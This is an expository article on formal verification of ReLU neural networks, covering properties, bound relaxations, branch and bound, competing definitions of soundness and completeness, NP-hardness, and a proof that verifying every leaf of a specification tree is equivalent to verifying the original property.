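# Soundness and completeness of neural network verifiers that split a property into parts

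## Networks, properties and how a verifier bounds an output

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. Its goal is to determine whether a trained neural network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. Testing cannot settle this, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs and each test covers only one. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof and returns one of three results: Verified, Counterexample (with an input that produces an unacceptable output), or Unknown if it gives up. Most verifiers that aim for exact answers split a hard question into easier ones and settle each separately. Such a verifier is sound if it is never wrong when it returns Verified or Counterexample, and complete if it always ends with one of those two results.

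### Networks and properties

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the output a score for each label the image could have. A feed-forward network computes this function layer by layer, without loops. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds them up with a constant to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active if z ≥ 0, in which case it outputs z, and otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

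People can write down narrow statements about how a network's outputs must relate to its inputs, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. They cannot prove that a network recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define mathematically what it is for a picture to show a cat. The property (φ, ψ) is the claim that every input satisfying the input condition φ gives an output satisfying the output condition ψ. This notation comes from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), where φ describes a connected region of inputs and ψ is typically a linear inequality on the outputs. A counterexample is an input that satisfies φ but whose output violates ψ, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

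Albarghouthi's textbook includes a property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The network gives each steering action a score, and the aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. φ requires that the intruding aircraft be at least 55,947 feet away, that the aircraft's own velocity be at least 1,145 and that the intruder's be at most 60. Under those conditions, ψ requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500. This modest requirement is meant to keep the network from overreacting to a slow, distant aircraft, and devising it took people who knew the system.

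Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. It concerns one image x₀, which the network labels y, and a small number ε. The input condition allows any image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x₀ by at most ε. The output condition requires y to score higher than every other label. For a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the allowed images form a box in 784 dimensions. The property is local because it covers only the images in this box, so a proof for one handwritten 7 does not show that the network labels 7s outside the box correctly.

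### The query asks for a violation

The query given to a verifier usually describes a violation of the property, which is an input that satisfies φ and whose output breaks ψ. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the rule for the field's annual contest, where tools treat each specification as the definition of a counterexample and read queries in a shared language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) has since given the language a similar formal meaning, in which a query is satisfiable exactly when some assignment to the inputs makes all its assertions true.

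Reversing the question turns an "and" into an "or". Local robustness requires y to beat every other label, so a violation occurs when at least one other label ties with or beats y. Papers also differ on whether the output property describes the good outputs or the bad ones, so readers have to check each time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses 𝒬 for the bad outputs of a query, whereas ψ above describes the good ones.

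An unsatisfiable answer requires a proof that no counterexample exists, and Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that failing to find one is not enough. They also show how to reduce the search to a problem about a single number. If ψ requires a weighted sum of the outputs to exceed b, an extra layer can compute that sum minus b. The property then holds if the smallest value of this new output over the whole region is positive, and that value is the margin by which it holds. Extra units that take a maximum reduce conditions joined by "and" or "or" to a single number in the same way.

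Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard because of the ReLUs, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Without the ReLUs, it would be a linear program, the minimisation of a linear expression under linear inequalities, for which fast solvers exist. A verifier seldom needs the exact minimum, because a proven lower bound suffices if it is high enough to satisfy ψ.

### A network with three neurons

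Consider a network with one input x, where −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, three hidden neurons and one output o:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- h3 = ReLU(x + 1)
- o = 2·h2 − h1 + h3

Here φ is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and ψ, the property to prove, is o ≥ 0.8. The query is whether any x in that interval gives o < 0.8.

The network is small enough to solve by hand. When x ≥ 0, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x + 1, so o = −x + x + 1 = 1. When x < 0, h1 = 0, h2 = −x and h3 = x + 1, so o = −2x + x + 1 = 1 − x, which rises from 1 to 2 as x falls from 0 to −1. The true output runs from 1 to 2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.2 and the query is unsatisfiable. With a threshold of 1.2, the query would be satisfiable because x = 0.5 gives o = 1, a counterexample.

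The calculations above use exact arithmetic on real numbers, but deployed networks use rounded floating-point numbers. Because this difference matters, Roy and colleagues require anyone who writes a query to explicitly permit real-number reasoning.

The hand calculation worked because, once we know which neurons are active, every ReLU is either z or 0 and the whole network is an affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant. Two cases covered the interval. In general, n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) examines an image classifier with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, which has too many cases to check one at a time.

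### Bounding the output

The verifier contains an analyser, which examines one problem at a time, usually by computing a bound on the output. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which works out a lowest and highest value for each neuron and then combines them. In the example, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, and h3 lies between 0 and 2. The lowest output comes from h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0, which gives o ≥ −1. This bound is correct but useless. h1 = 1 requires x = 1 and h3 = 0 requires x = −1, so the two values can't occur together. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x.

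A better analyser keeps x in the calculation. It first sorts the neurons by the range [l, u] of their pre-activations over the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, its output is always 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the analyser can replace it with a linear equation without loss. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. It is active for some inputs in the region and may be inactive for others, and no single linear equation describes it.

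For unstable neurons the analyser uses a relaxation, a convex set that contains every true behaviour of the neuron and possibly some false ones. The standard choice is the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers (2017) used in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It replaces h = ReLU(z) by three inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With z on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis, the graph of the ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises in a straight line to (u, u). The third inequality bounds h above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which closes the graph into a triangle. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that this triangle is the convex hull of the graph, so for one neuron with known l and u, no smaller convex set contains the graph.

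The example has two unstable neurons and one stable neuron.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Range | Status | What the analyser assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | [−1, 1] | unstable | h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 |
| h2 | −x | [−1, 1] | unstable | h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ −x, h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2 |
| h3 | x + 1 | [0, 2] | stable, active | h3 = x + 1 |

Now minimise o = 2·h2 − h1 + h3 under these constraints. Since h2 enters with a plus sign, the minimum puts it as low as the triangle allows, at max(0, −x). Since h1 enters with a minus sign, the minimum puts it as high as possible, at (x + 1)/2. That leaves

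o ≥ 2·max(0, −x) − (x + 1)/2 + (x + 1) = 2·max(0, −x) + (x + 1)/2.

For x ≥ 0 the right-hand side is (x + 1)/2, which has its minimum of 1/2 at x = 0. For x < 0 it is 1/2 − 3x/2, which is larger than 1/2. So the relaxed lower bound is 1/2.

The third inequality makes the bound tighter than the one from Reluplex, an early verifier. Bunel and colleagues describe Reluplex's relaxation, which replaces the sloping line with a flat ceiling, h ≤ u. In the example, h1 ≤ 1 is then the only upper limit on h1, and the bound drops to 0.

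Many current tools use bound propagation instead of a linear-programming solver. Bound propagation passes linear bounds backwards through the layers and scales to networks with millions of neurons, according to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For each unstable neuron, it replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with a single line, h ≥ αz, whose slope α is between 0 and 1. In the example this gives o ≥ 1/2 + (1/2 − 2α)x, where α is the slope for h2. Over the interval, the lower bound is 0 when α = 0 and −1 when α = 1. When α = 1/4, the x term cancels and the bound is 0.5 again, the best any slope can give here. The α-CROWN method, which Chiu and colleagues build on, searches for good slopes automatically.

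### Why the analyser answers Unknown

Because the relaxation contains all true behaviours, its minimum is never above the true minimum. A relaxed bound of 0.8 or more would have proved the property, but a bound of 0.5 proves only that o ≥ 0.5, so the analyser must return Unknown even though the property holds.

The minimisation also returns the point where it reached 0.5, which is x = 0, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0, h3 = 1. To check whether this is a real counterexample, the verifier runs the actual network on x = 0, which gives h1 = ReLU(0) = 0 and an output of 1. The point is spurious because it breaks the output condition only in the relaxation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls such a result a false alarm.

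The whole error comes from h1. At z = 0 the top edge of its triangle is at 0.5 while the ReLU gives 0, so the output bound is also off by 0.5. In general the gap at z = 0 is −ul/(u − l), which shrinks as the range of the pre-activation narrows. Conversely, Chiu and colleagues note that as the allowed perturbation grows, the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the relaxations loosen. How much this matters depends on the property. The same triangles give an exact upper bound of 2 on o, so an analyser using them would prove o ≤ 2 at the first attempt.

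The usual response to an Unknown is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open problems, which at first holds only the original property, and runs the analyser on each. It closes the problems that are Verified, and it stops and reports a genuine counterexample if it finds one. If the result is Unknown, it splits the problem, usually into two, and adds the parts to the list. It can cut the input region into smaller pieces, or it can pick an unstable neuron and assume z ≥ 0 in one part and z < 0 in the other, which makes that neuron linear in both. Ugare and colleagues record these splits in a specification tree, whose root is the original property and whose leaves are the problems not split further. The procedure ends with Verified when no open problem remains, but the property may also turn out to be false after an Unknown at the root. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the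 first analysis gives a bound of −2.1, where a positive bound would have proved the property, and the suspected counterexample is spurious. Two rounds of splitting produce four subproblems. The analyser verifies two, returns another spurious counterexample for the third, and finds a true counterexample in the fourth.

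## What soundness and completeness mean for a verifier

Researchers agree that a sound verifier never gives a wrong answer and a complete verifier always gives an answer, but they define the two terms differently in detail, so a verifier that counts as complete in one paper can count as incomplete in another.

### The convention used here

A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong definite answer. This combines two requirements:

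- If it returns Verified, every input that satisfies φ gives an output that satisfies ψ.
- If it returns Counterexample, the input it reports satisfies φ and gives an output that violates ψ.

Unknown makes no claim about the network, so it cannot break soundness. Nor can running forever.

A verifier is complete if it always stops and returns Verified or Counterexample, for every network and property of the kind it accepts. Taken alone, this does not require the answer to be right. If the verifier is also sound, it must return Verified whenever the property holds, since it has to give a definite answer and Counterexample would be wrong. (A weaker guarantee, δ-completeness, lets a verifier reject a property that holds by less than a chosen margin.)

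### How other definitions differ

Ugare and colleagues define a complete verifier as one that returns Verified if and only if the property holds. The "only if" half rules out a false Verified, so this definition of completeness includes half of soundness. Their formula doesn't specify what the verifier returns when the property fails, but they add in prose that it returns a counterexample. They use "sound" only for the analyser, which must be right whenever it returns Verified or Counterexample but may also return Unknown.

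*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness in this sense does not restrict when the verifier may return "false", so a sound verifier can report false counterexamples. Completeness does not restrict what the verifier returns when the property fails, so a complete verifier can return "unknown" for every property that fails. Both definitions concern the network in exact arithmetic, and the paper is mainly about why soundness there does not carry over to the deployed network.

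In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds exactly when the property does hold, and complete if it terminates. Ugare and colleagues call this soundness condition completeness.

Soundness and completeness can also describe a calculus, a set of rules for transforming a query step by step until it reaches "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call their calculus sound because both results are always correct, and complete because some sequence of steps leads to a result from any starting point. A program could still apply the rules in an order that never reaches a result, so they separately prove termination for a strategy that splits a ReLU after repairing it too many times.

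Albarghouthi applies the terms "sound" and "complete" to the formula that encodes a network. An encoding is sound if it includes every behaviour of the network and complete if it adds no others. The triangle relaxation is sound but incomplete, because it allows h1 = 0.5 at x = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0. Albarghouthi says that a sound encoding lets a verifier find proofs and a complete one lets it find counterexamples. A verifier that starts from an incomplete encoding can still be complete if splitting eventually removes the extra behaviours.

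### Testing the definitions on extreme verifiers

Four useless verifiers show where the definitions differ. Three ignore the network, and each always returns one fixed answer. The fourth tries a fixed number of inputs, returns Counterexample if any of them violates the property, and otherwise returns Verified. The table applies Ugare and colleagues' definition of a sound analyser to the whole program.

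| Verifier | Convention used here | Ugare and colleagues | Szász and colleagues | Boetius and Leue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unknown | sound, incomplete | sound, incomplete | sound, incomplete | unsound, complete |
| Always Verified | unsound, complete | unsound, incomplete | unsound, complete | unsound, complete |
| Always Counterexample | unsound, complete | unsound, incomplete | sound, incomplete | unsound, complete |
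| Search, then Verified | unsound, complete | unsound, incomplete | unsound, complete | unsound, complete |

A verifier that always answers Unknown is sound under three of the conventions, so soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful. It is unsound under Boetius and Leue's definition because it fails to report properties that hold. An equally useless verifier that always answers Verified is complete under every convention except that of Ugare and colleagues.

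People might mistake the search for a verifier. Szász and colleagues point out that it is complete, because if no counterexample exists, it finds none and correctly answers "true". It is unsound because it also answers "true" when it overlooks a counterexample. For example, the three-neuron network from the previous section has outputs from 1 to 2, so it violates the property o ≤ 1.99, but only for x below −0.99, which is 0.5% of the interval. A search that tries 100 random inputs misses that strip about 61% of the time and then wrongly returns Verified. Following the gradient towards a violation would help here but not in general, because gradient descent cannot guarantee that the minimum it finds is the global one (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*).

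All the conventions require a sound and complete verifier to return Verified exactly when the property holds. They differ only in what it must return when the property is false. Szász and colleagues' definitions allow Unknown in that case. If such a verifier always stopped, Unknown would prove that the property is false, but the user would not get an input that violates it.

The choice of definitions matters more when a verifier has only one of the two guarantees. Under Ugare and colleagues' definition, one false Verified would make a verifier incomplete, even if it always reached an answer. Under Szász and colleagues' definitions, a proof of soundness would not show that reported counterexamples are real. Under Boetius and Leue's definitions, a verifier that sometimes answers Unknown for a true property would be unsound, even if it never makes a false claim. The convention used here separates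 wrong answers from missing ones, which is useful because they usually have different causes.

### Completeness is not speed

Completeness guarantees an answer after finitely many steps but doesn't limit how many. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check the rule about distant, slower aircraft from the previous section on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex proved the rule for 41 networks in a total of 394,517 seconds, or about 110 hours, and timed out on the other four. The underlying method is complete, so it would have settled those four eventually, but it could have taken too long to be useful.

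Any practical time limit turns a complete method into an incomplete program, because the program has to return Unknown when time runs out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the annual competition's time limits in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a limit for each query, and the limits may total at most six hours per benchmark, enough for, say, 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. A timeout scores zero, the same as Unknown, so a fast incomplete tool can beat a complete one that needs an hour per query.

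### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect long running times. They considered the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and claimed that this problem is NP-complete. This means that it is both in NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

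To show hardness, they translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The translation has three steps:

1. Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
2. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). If all three terms are 0, then y = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1.
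3. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, and the query asks for an input that makes the sum equal n.

If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, such an input would exist exactly when the formula has a solution. But real-valued inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so such an input can exist even when the formula has no solution. For example, the clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" contradict each other, yet x = 1/2 gives y = 1 for both.

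Katz and colleagues therefore added a small circuit meant to keep every input within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it does not. The circuit computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, but for small ε the input x = 2ε gives exactly 0 and passes. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 forces a true-or-false choice.

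Sälzer and Lange found a second gap in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, which anyone can check by running the network, but they did not rule out that every suitable input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used a list of which ReLUs are active as the certificate instead. Once the list is fixed, the rest is a linear program. If that program has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, which a computer can find in polynomial time, so the theorem stands. Their argument also shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

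Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. When a network has few inputs, a verifier can go through all the regions on which the network is affine. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this kind of brute force is essentially optimal in how its running time depends on the number of inputs.

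### What the theorem implies for one query

Assuming P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on all ReLU networks, but any two of these are possible. Branch and bound can be sound and complete but not polynomial-time, interval arithmetic is sound and polynomial-time but incomplete, and a verifier that always answers Verified is complete and polynomial-time but unsound.

The theorem describes how the worst running time grows as networks get larger. It implies nothing about a single query, because for any particular query there is trivially a fast program that prints the right answer. Some queries are also easy to solve. For example, if every neuron is stable, one linear program can answer the query. Katz and colleagues' networks each had 2³⁰⁰ (roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but Reluplex needed only about 1.5 million splits to prove the aircraft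 rule for all 41 networks together.

Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that hard queries do not depend on carefully chosen weights and remain hard when a little random noise is added. The proof takes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and builds a network whose maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Telling formulas with u = 0 from those with u at least m/10 is NP-hard. A threshold midway between the maximum outputs for these two cases has a margin of at least m/60 on either side, which grows with the formula. If every weight and bias then receives random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the correct answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8). A sound and complete verifier that ran in expected polynomial time on every such noisy network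 would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which few researchers think exists.

Soltanalian adds that the result doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. It still assumes that an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, whereas in practice the network comes from training. How hard trained networks are to verify must still be determined mostly by experiment.

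### The two wrong answers

A false Counterexample result wastes effort, because engineers may retrain or reject a network that was fine. A false Verified result can lead them to put an unsafe network into service and stop testing it.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by confirming that the input satisfies φ, running the network once and seeing whether the output violates ψ. This takes far less time than the search did and requires no trust in the verifier. An answer of "verified" comes with no such input. Refuting it means finding a counterexample, which is the hard problem the verifier was supposed to solve. The same imbalance appears in complexity theory. If every true property had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists doubt.

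The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that returned Verified are wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only for a tool that is right more than 15 times out of 16. But if a counterexample exists and no tool finds it, a false Verified still earns 10 points.

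Even checking a counterexample can be inconclusive, because the reference run of the network uses rounded arithmetic. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy φ exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the organisers do not count the result against tools that answered Verified.

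In branch and bound, a verifier can catch a false counterexample to any subproblem by running the network on it before the search stops. But if the verifier wrongly marks a subproblem Verified, the search never examines that part of the input region again.

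## Why verifying all the leaves is equivalent to verifying the property

When branch and bound returns Verified, it has proved a set of smaller properties, each about part of the input region, but it has usually failed to prove the original property directly. In a worked example from Ugare and colleagues, the analyser returns Unknown for the original property and three subproblems, and Verified for the other five subproblems, which are the leaves. The verifier can rely on those five results alone because, by a short lemma, the original property holds exactly when the property at every leaf holds.

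### Split decisions and the specification tree

For a ReLU r with pre-activation z, Ugare and colleagues write r⁺ for the condition z ≥ 0 and r⁻ for the condition z < 0. A split decision is a choice of one of these two conditions. A specification split adds split decisions for some of the network's ReLUs to the input condition, which gives a property of the form

(φ ∧ d₁ ∧ … ∧ dₖ, ψ),

where ∧ means "and" and each dᵢ is either rᵢ⁺ or rᵢ⁻. The output condition ψ stays the same. Since k can be 0, the original property counts as a specification split of itself.

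For a fixed network, the input determines every pre-activation. So r⁺ is a condition on inputs, even when r is deep in the network, and φ ∧ r⁺ describes the inputs in the region that make r active. The set of these inputs may have a complicated shape, but the argument below doesn't depend on the shape.

A specification split has a stronger input condition than the original property, which is the sense in which Ugare and colleagues call it "stronger". The split property as a whole is weaker because it covers fewer inputs, so a proof at one leaf doesn't establish anything about the inputs outside that leaf.

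In a specification tree, every node has either two children or none, and the two edges below a node are labeled r⁺ and r⁻ for the same ReLU r. The root is (φ, ψ), and every other node adds to φ the split decisions on the path from the root to that node. Each split turns one leaf into two, so a tree with k splits has k + 1 leaves.

De Palma and colleagues give a small example, in which the verifier splits a robustness query on neuron 13 and then splits the inactive half again on neuron 11. The tree has three leaves, with these input conditions:

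- φ ∧ z₁₃ ≥ 0
- φ ∧ z₁₃ < 0 ∧ z₁₁ ≥ 0
- φ ∧ z₁₃ < 0 ∧ z₁₁ < 0

The leaf with z₁₃ ≥ 0 makes no assumption about neuron 11. In general, branches can stop at different depths and split different neurons.

### One split

Write φ → ψ for the property (φ, ψ). The proof rests on one fact about a single split:

(φ ∧ r⁺ → ψ) and (φ ∧ r⁻ → ψ)  ⟺  φ → ψ.

Ugare and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short.

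Suppose both properties on the left hold. Take any input x that satisfies φ, and let z be the pre-activation of neuron r at x. If z ≥ 0, then x satisfies φ ∧ r⁺, so its output satisfies ψ. If z < 0, then x satisfies φ ∧ r⁻, so its output satisfies ψ. Since x could be any input satisfying φ, the original property holds.

Conversely, suppose φ → ψ holds, and take any input that satisfies φ ∧ r⁺. It satisfies φ, so its output satisfies ψ. The same goes for φ ∧ r⁻.

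Inferring the parent from its children requires that every input satisfies r⁺ or r⁻. The converse requires only that φ ∧ r⁺ and φ ∧ r⁻ each imply φ, which is true for any r⁺ and r⁻.

### The example network

The three-neuron network from the first section outputs o = 2·h2 − h1 + h3, where h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and h3 = ReLU(x + 1). For −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the triangle relaxation gave only the bound o ≥ 0.5, short of the required 0.8. All of the error came from h1, so it is the natural neuron to split.

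| Leaf | Inputs | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output | Minimum output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 active | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0 | x + 1 | 1 | 1, everywhere |
| h1 inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | −x | x + 1 | 1 − x | 1, at x = 0 |

(Both leaves include x = 0 here, which departs slightly from the definition of r⁻ but does no harm, as explained below.)

Splitting h1 also makes h2 stable, because both neurons depend on the sign of x. An analyser that kept the old triangle for h2 would still get the right minimum. Since h2 enters the output with a plus sign, the minimum occurs on the triangle's lower edge, which coincides with the true ReLU. The minimum output is 1 on both leaves, above the threshold of 0.8, so by the one-split fact o ≥ 0.8 holds on the whole interval.

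If the threshold is 1.1 instead, the property is false. In the active leaf the output is 1 everywhere, so the analyser can report any point in it, say x = 0.5. Running the network gives h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0, h3 = 1.5 and o = 1, which is below 1.1. Since 0.5 also lies in the original interval, it is a counterexample to the original property, and the verifier can stop without examining the inactive leaf. (This verifier starts from the two leaves. One that began at the root would have tested x = 0, where the relaxation has its minimum, found an output of 1 and stopped before splitting.)

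### Any number of splits

Lemma 1 of Ugare and colleagues extends the one-split fact to every specification tree. If the tree has the root φ → ψ and the leaves φ₁ → ψ, …, φₘ → ψ, then

(φ₁ → ψ) and … and (φₘ → ψ)  ⟺  φ → ψ.

The proof is by induction on the number of splits. With no splits, the root is the only leaf, so verifying all the leaves is the same as verifying the property.

Now assume that the lemma holds for every tree with i splits, and take a tree with i + 1 splits. Its deepest split has two leaves as children. Removing those two leaves gives a tree with i splits, in which the node n that they came from is itself a leaf. Let φₙ be the input condition at n, r the ReLU split there, and L the claim that all the other leaves hold. By the induction assumption,

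L and (φₙ → ψ)  ⟺  φ → ψ.

The one-split fact, applied at n, allows us to replace φₙ → ψ by its two children:

L and (φₙ ∧ r⁺ → ψ) and (φₙ ∧ r⁻ → ψ)  ⟺  φ → ψ.

The left side now lists exactly the leaves of the larger tree, which completes the proof.

In De Palma and colleagues' tree, for example, the two leaves that fix neuron 11 are together equivalent to φ ∧ z₁₃ < 0 → ψ. Combining this with the leaf where z₁₃ ≥ 0 gives φ → ψ.

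The lemma applies to the tree at every stage of the search, including the last. Once the verifier has proved some of the leaves, the original property is equivalent to all the remaining leaves being true, so the verifier can delete proved subproblems from its list. The lemma concerns whether the leaves are true, not whether the analyser can prove them, so a verifier needs further premises for a guarantee.

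Likewise, if the verifier has a proven lower bound on the output at each leaf, the smallest of these is a lower bound for the whole region. One leaf with a weak bound therefore keeps the global bound low, however strong the others are. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes branch and bound as repeated splitting to raise the global lower bound until it exceeds zero or the verifier finds a counterexample.

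Papers that frame verification as a search for a violation state the same equivalence with both sides negated, so "and" becomes "or". *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) describes a search that ends either when one subproblem is satisfiable (so the original query is too) or when every path ends in an unsatisfiable node.

### What the lemma does not depend on

The lemma doesn't involve the network's weights. The tree's edges are labeled only with neurons and their assumed phases, so Ugare and colleagues point out that the tree depends only on the ReLUs in the architecture. The weights determine which inputs belong to each leaf and whether the property holds there. If the pre-activation of h1 were x − 0.3 instead of x, the boundary between its two leaves would move from 0 to 0.3, but every input would still belong to one of them. A verifier can therefore reuse an old tree after the weights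 change.

The lemma also does not depend on the order of the splits. Swisa and Katz consider a network with output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and ask whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. Splitting first on the neuron with pre-activation 2x₁ immediately settles the case x₁ ≤ 0. In that case x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 too, so both neurons output 0 and no violation is possible.

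Splitting first on the other neuron is less effective. In the half with x₁ ≥ x₂, the first neuron must be active because x₂ is never negative, although Swisa and Katz say that neither half determines its phase. The half with x₁ ≤ x₂ does leave it undetermined. The order of splits affects only how much work remains. The input (0.3, 0.7) gives an output of −0.6 and belongs to some leaf of every possible tree, so no correct order can remove the violation.

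The proof works for any condition and its negation, not just those about ReLUs, so it also covers splits of the input region and other kinds of split.

### Following one input down the tree

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a parallel result without induction. Their solver, DeepInc, records a Reluplex search as a binary tree whose edges carry the assumptions x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0, where x is the pre-activation of a neuron. Let A(v) be the conjunction of the assumptions on the path from the root to a leaf v. They show that the disjunction of A(v) over all leaves is always true, so every input satisfies the assumptions of at least one leaf. Therefore, the property holds if and only if it holds under A(v) for every leaf v.

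They say only that the disjunction is true "from the construction" of the tree. For any input, we can trace a path from the root. At each node, we compute the pre-activation of the neuron split there and follow an edge whose condition is true. At least one of the two conditions always holds. The tree is finite, so the path ends at a leaf, and the input satisfies every assumption along the path.

Both proofs depend on the fact that at each node every input satisfies at least one of the two conditions. Ugare and colleagues' induction adds one split at a time and considers all inputs at once, while the path argument follows one input through all the splits. The path argument is easier to adapt when a program changes the tree.

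Before examining the leaves, DeepInc computes bounds on the neurons of the modified network and deletes any edge whose condition contradicts them, along with everything below that edge. Suppose the example network's region were 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1. DeepInc would delete the edge for x ≤ 0, leaving the assumption x ≥ 0. That assumption is not always true, since x = −1 violates it, but this doesn't matter because −1 is outside the region. After such deletions, every input that satisfies φ must still satisfy the assumptions of some remaining leaf. This premise is weaker than the one Yang and colleagues state, but it is enough for their theorem to hold.

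Deleting these leaves is safe because no input in the region reaches them, and a property holds automatically when there are no inputs to violate it. Such empty leaves are common. If inactive means z < 0, splitting all three neurons of the example network gives eight leaves, five of which contain no input from −1 to 1. For instance, h1 and h2 cannot both be inactive, because x would have to be both negative and positive.

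### Covering, containment and disjointness

Suppose a verifier replaces the property (φ, ψ) by several properties (φ₁, ψ), …, (φₘ, ψ), by whatever method. Papers often run together three conditions on the parts:

- Covering: every input that satisfies φ satisfies at least one φᵢ.
- Containment: every input that satisfies some φᵢ also satisfies φ.
- Disjointness: no input satisfies more than one φᵢ.

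Covering ensures that if every part holds, so does the original property. Containment ensures that a counterexample to any part is also a counterexample to the original. Neither conclusion requires the parts to be disjoint. A specification tree always satisfies containment, because each split only adds assumptions to φ. It satisfies covering because the two edges below each node represent the two phases of the same neuron.

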